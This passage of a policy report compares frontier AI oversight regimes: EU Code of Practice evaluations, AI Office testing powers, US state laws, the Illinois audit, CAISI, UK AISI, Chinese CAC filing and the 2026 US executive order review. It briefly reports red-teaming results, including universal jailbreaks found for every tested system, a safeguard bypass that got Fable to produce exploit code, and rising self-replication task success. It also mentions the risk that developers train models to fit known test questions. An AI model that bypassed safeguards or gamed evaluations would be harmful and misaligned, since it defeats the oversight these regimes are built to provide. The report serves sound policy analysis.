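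Under the Code, a developer has to give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, by the same standard that applies to its own testing team. Depending on the test, this can include the model's written reasoning, its raw outputs, relevant training data and earlier test results. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. The requirement's weak point is that the Code doesn't specify how much access is adequate for each kind of test. Outside evaluators have typically had limited access and little time.

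The Code has two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which is judged separately for each risk. Suppose A releases a cheaper version of its flagship that scores no higher on general and biology benchmarks but clearly higher on hacking. A could skip outside evaluators for biological weapons but would need them for cyber offence.

No outside evaluator needs to have tested the earlier model. A developer can use any model that was already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 for comparison, if it knows that model well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. In theory, a developer could therefore justify a new model by comparing it with one that only the developer itself had tested.

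The other exception is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. According to the European Commission text, the developer must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the missing evaluation in its Model Report, the document on a model's risks and tests that signatories give the AI Office. The Code doesn't cover cases where evaluators decline because the developer offers too little money or access, so the AI Office would have to judge whether the search was genuine.

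After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not misusing customers' data. Developer B, the Chinese lab that publishes its weights, could provide most of this access through the public download.

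The Code's first draft named the AI Office as a possible tester before deployment, alongside outside evaluators, according to The Decoder. The final Code gives the office no routine role in testing.

### The Commission's power to test a model itself

The AI Office can test a model under Article 92 of the AI Act whether or not the developer has signed the Code. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the office to do this to check a provider's compliance if the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) presents the alert as a condition, but "in particular" suggests that the office can also act without one.

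The office first consults the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The office may then question the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before the Commission formally requests access. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows the Commission to request access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see which questions the testers ask. This helps because a developer that knew the questions could train the next version to handle them.

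The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, either from the Scientific Panel or through an open call. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A ban would be hard to apply because many people with experience testing frontier models gained it by working for a developer.

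### How California and New York dropped outside evaluation

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, California's governor commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy. The report, published in June 2025, proposed outside evaluation of models. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. New York's RAISE bill contained a similar duty from the start, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition, before the governor signed the bill.

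Both laws kept a disclosure duty instead. A large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework its approach to using third parties, and summarise in its transparency report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by writing that it used none. However, if it promises outside testing in its framework, it must keep that promise.

### The Illinois audit

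Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

The Illinois audit covers compliance, and the auditor does not have to test the model. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of the developer's obligations under the act, and the law firm Cooley describes it similarly. The Illinois General Assembly text is narrower. It limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and related statements, which excludes incident reporting and most whistleblower protections.

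Suppose A's framework promises a laboratory trial with novices. The auditor would check that A ran the trial, recorded the results and applied its own threshold. If A gave the novices so little time that the trial understated the danger, the auditor would have no clear duty to object unless the framework promised a minimum time. An auditor with good technical staff might raise the problem anyway, since the audit report can recommend improvements.

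The independence rules are fairly basic. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the act doesn't require it to change auditors periodically, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The act partly counters this by requiring the auditor to describe its methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor to sign the results.

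Auditors can see all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't expressly give them access to the model. Auditors need experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring such specialists. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but are far less settled for AI safety.

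### CAISI's agreements with five developers

MeriTalk reports that CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

These agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where officials can use knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that they couldn't share with a private evaluator. This work is separate from the classified benchmarking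 under Executive Order 14409.

CAISI can test a model without an agreement if the model's weights are public. NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI could test B's model in the same way, but only after B had published the weights.

CAISI can't block a release, and companies can ignore its findings. Its influence inside the government is also uncertain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted Mythos and Fable in June, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports the departure of CAISI's director, Chris Fall. The head of NIST took over temporarily. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's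 operating budget at $15 million, which it considers too little for the agency's tasks.

### What UK AISI has found and what it can't demand

Developers often give UK AISI access to a model before release, sometimes with safeguards removed, and the institute runs its own tests. It can report weaknesses privately to the developer, who can then fix them before launch.

The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 gave results for many models. The best models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself, success rates rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The institute also found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, for every system it tested. But the time needed to find one for biological misuse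 rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Because there were only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the result shows that Mythos can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, but is weaker evidence of how it would do against a well-protected bank.

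UK AISI can't require a developer to hand over an unreleased model, supply a version without safeguards or explain how it trained the model. It also can't delay a launch to finish its tests. If a developer sent a model two days before release, the institute would have to accept the short deadline or refuse the work. Its published findings can embarrass a company, but this may make other companies less willing to cooperate.

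### Company assessments and official tests in China

In the first of the two checks in a Chinese filing, the provider assesses its own service or commissions an outside body to do so, using the question banks and pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025. An outside body may be more objective, but it still works for the provider.

The authorities then do their own testing. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that officials from the CAC's local offices were putting large batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others, many of them about political subjects and Xi Jinping. The officials also reviewed training data and safety procedures. An employee of a Hangzhou company said a special team carried out the audit in the company's conference room. The company failed the first time and received no clear explanation. It consulted its peers, adjusted the model and passed on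 the second attempt, after months of work.

This account is more than two years old, and officials may now work differently. But it shows that a model that scores well on the provider's own questions may still do badly when officials test it, because they can ask different questions.

The Interim Measures also let the authorities inspect a service after launch. The provider must then explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and give any necessary technical help. These are strong powers to obtain information, but regulators appear to use them mainly to check content.

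### The dispute over compulsory outside evaluation

Industry critics objected that the Code's rule on outside evaluators went beyond the AI Act, which doesn't require them. The position paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* also argues that the draft's demand for "non-restrictive" access, engineering support and computing budgets went far beyond existing practice, in which developers gave selected testers access under strict security conditions. It recommends more flexible outside checks after release, such as independent research and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws).

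In the best-known reply, quoted by CSIS, Yoshua Bengio says companies should not "grade their own homework". Bengio is a leading AI researcher who chaired one of the Code's working groups. A developer that has spent billions on a model and announced a launch date has strong reasons to interpret a doubtful result favourably. Even honest testers can miss a problem because they share the assumptions of the people who built the model.

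Bengio's argument is stronger than the objection based on the Act's wording, because a company that rejects outside evaluation can decline to sign the Code. Bug bounties are useful, but they usually cover the public version with its safeguards on, and they start too late to inform the release decision. The security objection is more serious, since each additional person with access to an unprotected model could leak it. The final Code addresses this by requiring evaluators to have secure systems and letting developers add their own protections, such as testing on the company's premises.

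MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard. The endorsement may not extend to a compulsory audit, which only Illinois requires.

### Independence, expertise, access and capacity

None of the outside checkers is strong in every respect.

| Checker | Independence | Expertise | Access | Capacity |
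|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator under the EU Code | Chosen by the developer, but not financially dependent on it | Must know the risk and how to test models | Should match that of the developer's testing team | Few qualified evaluators |
| EU AI Office | Independent of developers | Small technical unit, can appoint experts | Up to employee level, by legal demand | Well short of recommended staffing |
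| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Chosen and paid by the developer, no financial interest | Auditing, with safety specialists | Documents, no express right to the model | Untested |
| CAISI | Government body that needs developers' cooperation | Strong on national security | Unreleased models, by agreement | $15 million operating budget |
| UK AISI | Government body that needs developers' cooperation | Strong across several risks | Unreleased models, by agreement | More than 100 technical specialists |
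| CAC and its local offices | Independent of developers, but enforce political rules | Strong on content | Service and information on training, by legal demand | Used to a large volume of filings |

The EU has the strongest formal powers, while the UK has the best-documented technical results. In a statement reproduced with the European Commission text, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter urged the EU to copy UK AISI's recruitment. The institute used head-hunters, unusually high pay for government work and fast hiring to attract people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chairs wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. In May 2026, Christoph still described the unit as small and cited the policy organisation Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

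The AI Office can't realistically repeat every developer's tests. As a rough estimate, if five people spent 20 business days testing a model for each of the Code's four named risks, that would take 400 working days, or nearly two years of one person's time. Testing 30 models a year would occupy about 55 people full-time, not counting the work of reading Model Reports and investigating complaints. The AI Office can examine a few models closely and rely on outside evaluators for the rest, which makes their independence more important.

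If the regulator chose the evaluator and charged developers for the cost, evaluators would lose much of their incentive to please the developers they test. Illinois already does part of this. Levi and colleagues note that the state agency can divide its administrative costs among the large frontier developers, though each developer will still choose and pay its own auditor.

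## When testing and filing must be finished: before or at release

Outside evaluators and officials can influence a release only if they see the model early enough. In China, a public chatbot must pass its filing before it opens, so in practice the developer needs permission to launch. In the EU, developers must finish their risk assessment before release and normally have to submit a report by release day, but they don't have to wait for a reply. The three American state laws require developers to publish a report by launch.

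### The steps of a Chinese filing

China's written rules give little sign that providers need permission to launch. The Interim Measures require providers to carry out a security assessment and then file under an older regulation on recommendation algorithms, which allows filing up to ten working days after a service starts. In practice, regulators treat chatbots more strictly. In 2024, Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process told Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, that officials were testing public models before launch and could keep them offline until satisfied.

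Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, with one filing for the algorithm and another for the generative AI service. The usual order is as follows:

1. The provider files its algorithm with the central CAC. Bit Wise calls this step largely a formality, but it still takes up to 40 working days according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*, a guide from a company that sells help with Chinese market entry.
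2. The provider completes its security assessment. It attaches its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provider submits these documents to the CAC's provincial office and opens test accounts so that officials can question the model. If the answers don't satisfy them, the provider adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds.
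4. The central CAC reviews the application. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices do their own testing or mainly pass documents on, and practice may differ between provinces.
5. The provincial office announces the accepted service, and the central CAC later adds it to the national list. The live product must display its model name and filing number, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

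Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), a consultancy's guide, puts the total time for a generative AI filing at three to six months. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the city's average from four months to two (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). Both figures may be right, since Beijing has more filed models than anywhere else in China and its officials have the most practice. Some filings also take longer than the average. Four months is a sensible planning figure for a developer without a record of successful filings.

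Products that only call an already filed model through an API can use a simpler process called registration, which ends at the provincial office. Filings and registrations have both grown quickly, according to official counts in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*.

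| | Services filed nationally | Products registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| Added in 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| Total on February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 |

The CAC accepted about 37 filings a month in 2025, so the procedure does not stop companies from launching chatbots in large numbers. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so the counts don't show how often officials held a model back. In May 2024, the Chinese news site 36Kr estimated that developers had successfully filed only about 45 percent of the country's 305 models. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public service.

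Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only have to register their assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan for public chatbots. A provider can adjust its model and try again rather than failing outright, but it can't open the service in the meantime.

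### The EU's deadlines before release

In the EU, duties under the AI Act begin long before the final report. They apply from the start of the main training run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), and the two-week period for notifying the Commission often begins even earlier.

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a signatory must confirm its safety framework, meaning complete the internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days of that approval.

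For a large model with a long training run, the four-week limit comes first. The other limit, two weeks before release, matters when a developer crosses the threshold late. If extra training pushes a model above 10^25 FLOP and the developer notifies the Commission five weeks before release, it has only three weeks to confirm its framework.

During development, signatories run lighter tests, which can be automated, at points they chose in advance, such as after a given amount of training compute. They must complete the full assessment before placing the model on the market, and give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they do so.

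The Code allows a developer to delay the Model Report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately provides an interim report with its detailed reasons for judging the risk acceptable. The developer could use this time to write up its methods and results, but the Code doesn't allow it to delay testing whether the model is dangerous.

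The Code has no waiting period after submission, so a developer can release a model the same day it sends the Model Report. The AI Office may already know the model well by then, because the European Commission encourages informal contact during training and describes technical dialogues with developers as its first choice for checking compliance. Officials can use this contact to raise objections early, but it doesn't give them a veto over the release.

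Developers that haven't signed the Code have the same two weeks to notify the Commission, but no fixed date for a framework or Model Report. On its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the European Commission tells them to submit a report on how they intend to comply, using the same secure platform as signatories. Following the Code's dates is the safest way to avoid a dispute about timing.

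### Publication at launch in the American states

In California, a frontier developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York and Illinois have the same rule. No state official has to read the report before the model is released.

The state laws set no deadline for tests, but a large frontier developer can't leave them until after release, because the report it must publish by release has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also complete any pre-release testing its framework promises.

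In New York and Illinois, the disclosure statement is due earlier, before development starts there, but it contains no test results.

### A launch calendar for Developer A

Developer A, the large American company, signs the Code and plans to release its 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP model in the EU and the United States in the second half of 2027. It commits the computing power 30 weeks before release and trains the model for 16 weeks.

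| Weeks before release | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | A knows that the model will cross the threshold | – |
| 28 | Last date to notify the Commission; training starts | Disclosure statements in place in New York and Illinois |
| 24 | Last date to confirm the framework; AI Office gets it by week 23 | A publishes any material change to its state framework within 30 days |
| 16 to 12 | Public call for outside evaluators; training ends in week 12 | – |
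| 12 to 8 | Fine-tuning and first safeguards | Same work |
| 8 to 4 | Full evaluations by A and outside evaluators, 20 business days | Same tests, plus any that A's framework promises |
| 4 to 0 | Stronger safeguards, repeat tests and the decision to release | Optional federal access, up to 30 days before release |
| 0 | Model Report, or an interim report | Transparency report on A's website |
| 3 weeks after | Last date for a delayed Model Report | – |

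The notification, framework and reporting dates come from the Act, the Code or the state laws. The other dates are planning assumptions based on the Code, which suggests 20 business days for most evaluations and the same for a public call.

The last month is the weak point in the schedule. If the evaluations show that the model has reached a higher risk tier, A has to improve its safeguards and assess the risk again. A second full round of testing would take all 20 of the remaining business days, leaving no time to build the safeguards. Any serious finding would therefore delay the launch or tempt A to shorten the repeat tests. A company that wants its testers to be able to report serious findings should add at least a month to the schedule.

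### A launch calendar for Developer B

Developer B, the Chinese lab, wants to launch a public chatbot in China and publish the weights of its 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP model worldwide on the same day. Suppose it signs the Code, trains for eight weeks and needs four months for the generative AI filing.

| Weeks before release | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | – | B knows that the model will cross the threshold |
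| 33 | Training starts | Last date to notify the Commission |
| 29 | – | Last date to confirm the framework; AI Office gets it by week 28 |
| 25 | Training ends; B files its algorithm | – |
| 25 to 17 | Fine-tuning and security assessment | Search for an authorised representative and outside evaluators |
| 17 | B submits the generative AI filing and opens test accounts | – |
| 17 to 0 | Official tests, adjustments and national review | Full evaluations in weeks 10 to 6, then safeguards and the decision to release |
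| 0 | Chatbot opens and displays its filing number | Representative in place; Model Report submitted; weights published |

If the filing takes six months instead of four, the chatbot launches about nine weeks late. B has no contractual or legal way to hurry the officials, so it shouldn't announce a launch date until they have accepted the filing.

Meeting the Chinese requirements can also interfere with EU testing, because each time B adjusts the model to satisfy Chinese officials, it changes the model that it has tested or is about to test for the EU. B can avoid this by freezing the version it will publish in week 10 and making later changes only to the Chinese chatbot.

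B could also publish the weights while officials were still questioning the chatbot, since publishing weights apparently needs no filing. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that some companies might launch abroad while they waited for a result at home.

### Testing again after an update

Developers keep changing their models after release, and a change can create a danger the original tests didn't cover. Suppose A wants to give its model a tool for running programs on users' computers six weeks after launch. The Code lists access to additional tools among the changes that can undermine an earlier risk assessment. If the new tool does, A has to complete a new full assessment and update the Model Report before releasing it. A can reuse any part of the old assessment that still holds. It must send the updated Model Report to the AI Office within five business days of approving the update.

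Events outside the developer's control can trigger a reassessment. For example, researchers might publish a technique that gets much stronger hacking performance from A's model. If A's reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, it must reassess the model, but the Code requires an update only within "a reasonable amount of time". The model can stay on the market in the meantime unless A can no longer consider the risk acceptable.

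The Code also requires developers to update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months. A developer can skip the update if nothing relevant about the model has changed, if a more capable model will replace it as the developer's most capable within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one for every identified risk. If that earlier model turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another model for comparison or complete the testing it skipped.

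In the American states, a substantially modified model needs a new transparency report at or before its deployment. California's act requires large frontier developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer could therefore define the term to exclude new tools and publish no new report when it adds one, even though the same change would require a full assessment in the EU.

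The State Administration for Market Regulation standard requires Chinese providers to have a procedure for repeating their own safety assessment after important updates, as did the 2024 requirements on which it builds. The Interim Measures also provide for changes to an existing filing. Neither the standard nor the Measures defines how large an update must be before officials test the model again, so a provider should ask its provincial office before releasing a major new version.

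### China's plans for wider control

China may extend its checks from public services to the models themselves. On June 29, 2026, a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better rules on science and technology ethics, testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation for controlling model releases. That is plausible because certification usually comes before a product goes on sale. But the call is not yet a rule specifying which models must be tested, who tests them and whether a failure prevents release.

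On November 3, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, said the government was speeding up AI legislation. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation department, promised safety standards covering a model's whole life cycle, according to iFeng's *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (2026). Developers would have to manage risks more thoroughly and disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision and with more room for error.

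The agency gave neither a draft law nor a date with these signals, and a developer's duties in December 2026 are still those in the Interim Measures. Officials have also been trying to make filing easier. In August 2024, the CAC's head promised to streamline it and reduce companies' costs, and a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was considering a thorough review for high-risk models only. A future law could combine quick registration for ordinary chatbots with stricter pre-release checks for the most capable models. B can prepare with little extra work by keeping good records of the capability tests it runs for the EU.

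### Delay against the chance to stop a dangerous release

A compulsory wait costs money even when the model is harmless. If a new model would raise A's yearly revenue of $20 billion by a tenth, a two-month wait would cost A about $330 million in sales. To make up for that loss, the wait would have to prevent the worst realistic harm in about one release in three if that harm were $1 billion, but only one in 300 if it were $100 billion. This calculation leaves out losses to users, such as security teams that could use the model to find flaws in their own software. Even so, the case for a wait depends mainly on how bad a rare disaster could be and how likely reviewers are to catch it.

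China's procedure is weak on the second condition. Its officials have the time and power to stop a launch, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to focus on content, and the filing standard has no test for dangerous capabilities. The EU requires the relevant tests but lets the developer decide whether to release, and its officials may receive the full results three weeks after release. The US state laws give officials no time to stop a launch.

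Late review does less damage when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can restrict or withdraw the model if a problem appears. Once weights are published, nobody can recall every copy. The case for a fixed interval between the Model Report and release is therefore strongest for open models near a dangerous tier. An interval of 20 business days would give the AI Office time to read the report and question the developer, but it would delay release by about a month.

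## The US federal review of new models before release

US state laws give officials no time to examine a model before launch. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 is meant to provide that time through voluntary agreements, under which developers can give federal agencies up to 30 days with their strongest models before other outsiders get them. Within four weeks of the order, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict a launch. The rules of the review were still secret in December.

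### The text of the order

Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register text, describes a process that developers can choose to enter:

1. The developer asks whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. The decision rests on a classified benchmark of what the model can do in cyber operations.
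3. If the model is covered, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so a partner stage delays the public launch further. Some press accounts instead count the 30 days back from public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage and no minimum for the government's own access. It also doesn't require the agencies to reach a verdict when their access ends.

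A developer can calculate whether its model exceeds a compute threshold, but it can't check the model's status against a secret benchmark. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also points out that the head of an intelligence agency makes the decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The clause against compulsory licensing covers only this section of the order, and a later section preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. An agency can therefore still restrict a model if another law authorizes it to do so.

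According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft from May gave the government much longer, up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. Trump declined to sign that version on May 21. PBS reported that he disliked parts of the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead in AI. A shorter review burdens developers less, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that it may be too short to find the risks, and that major developers could decline to take part.

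### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers for weeks to attack Fable's safeguards, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

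Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive suspending access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

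Anthropic argued that the bypass was trivial. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the Amazon report showed a gap in Fable's safeguards but no danger specific to Fable. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, but the government published no evidence against its result. The official quoted by Transformer gave a broader reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. That concern is about the model's general hacking ability, which a comparison based on one bypass doesn't address.

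The government didn't publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but a letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

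The department let a group of US organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and withdrew the controls entirely on June 30. Both models returned on July 1, though Mythos was still limited to approved organisations. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

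DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to a list of conditions. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick publicly explained the decision by saying that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

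### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

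OpenAI complied the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said that it had told the government which partners were taking part, and that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. It accepted the limit as the best route to a broad release within weeks.

OpenAI rated the model below the most dangerous tier of its own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working exploit on its own. A developer therefore can't assume that rating a model below its own top tier will prevent a federal request.

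Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The launch followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model that month, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework was complete by its August 1 deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On August 4, officials presented it to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been working partly from memory.

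In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, people briefed on the meetings said that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that it doesn't define either of the last two conditions. This may be broader than the order, which bases coverage on cyber capability alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fit the framework's description without reaching the NSA's threshold. A person quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 said that the government in effect expects developers to know when they are making a frontier model.

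Under the security rules, the model stays in a high-security environment for the 30 days, only some employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several agencies carry out the review and have encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant, because late changes to safeguards can make an early test worthless, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

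The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once released. This exclusion is strange because review before release is most valuable when the weights can't be withdrawn afterward. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the administration seems to fear a monopoly of a few closed American companies more than Chinese competition. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to seek the US government's goodwill, so they probably wouldn't take part in a voluntary process anyway, but that doesn't explain why the framework excludes American open models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include open models later.

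### Requests for disclosure and bills in Congress

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It argues on its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies can release products. According to Semafor, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework. The signatories listed in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute.

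The government first released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found almost no substance in them. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government answered that it was withholding all 30 relevant records in full. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the index the government had to supply. One record is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft executive order from May 24, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority.

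The government's reason for keeping the framework secret has also changed. In August, a White House official defended the secrecy by saying that the government doesn't have to broadcast things just because they are unclassified. In October, the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information. Officials may have classified it in the meantime, or the August remark may have been careless.

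The other 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. They draw on customer lists the companies had submitted. OpenAI had described its partner list only as information it shared with the government, but these messages suggest that officials approve the names. They also show that the practice continued into September.

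Several proposals in Congress would replace this arrangement with a statute:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House as H.R. 9925, would create a federal system of oversight for frontier models, as Restrepo (2026) describes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.
- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws.
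- Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal testing role, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports.

Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

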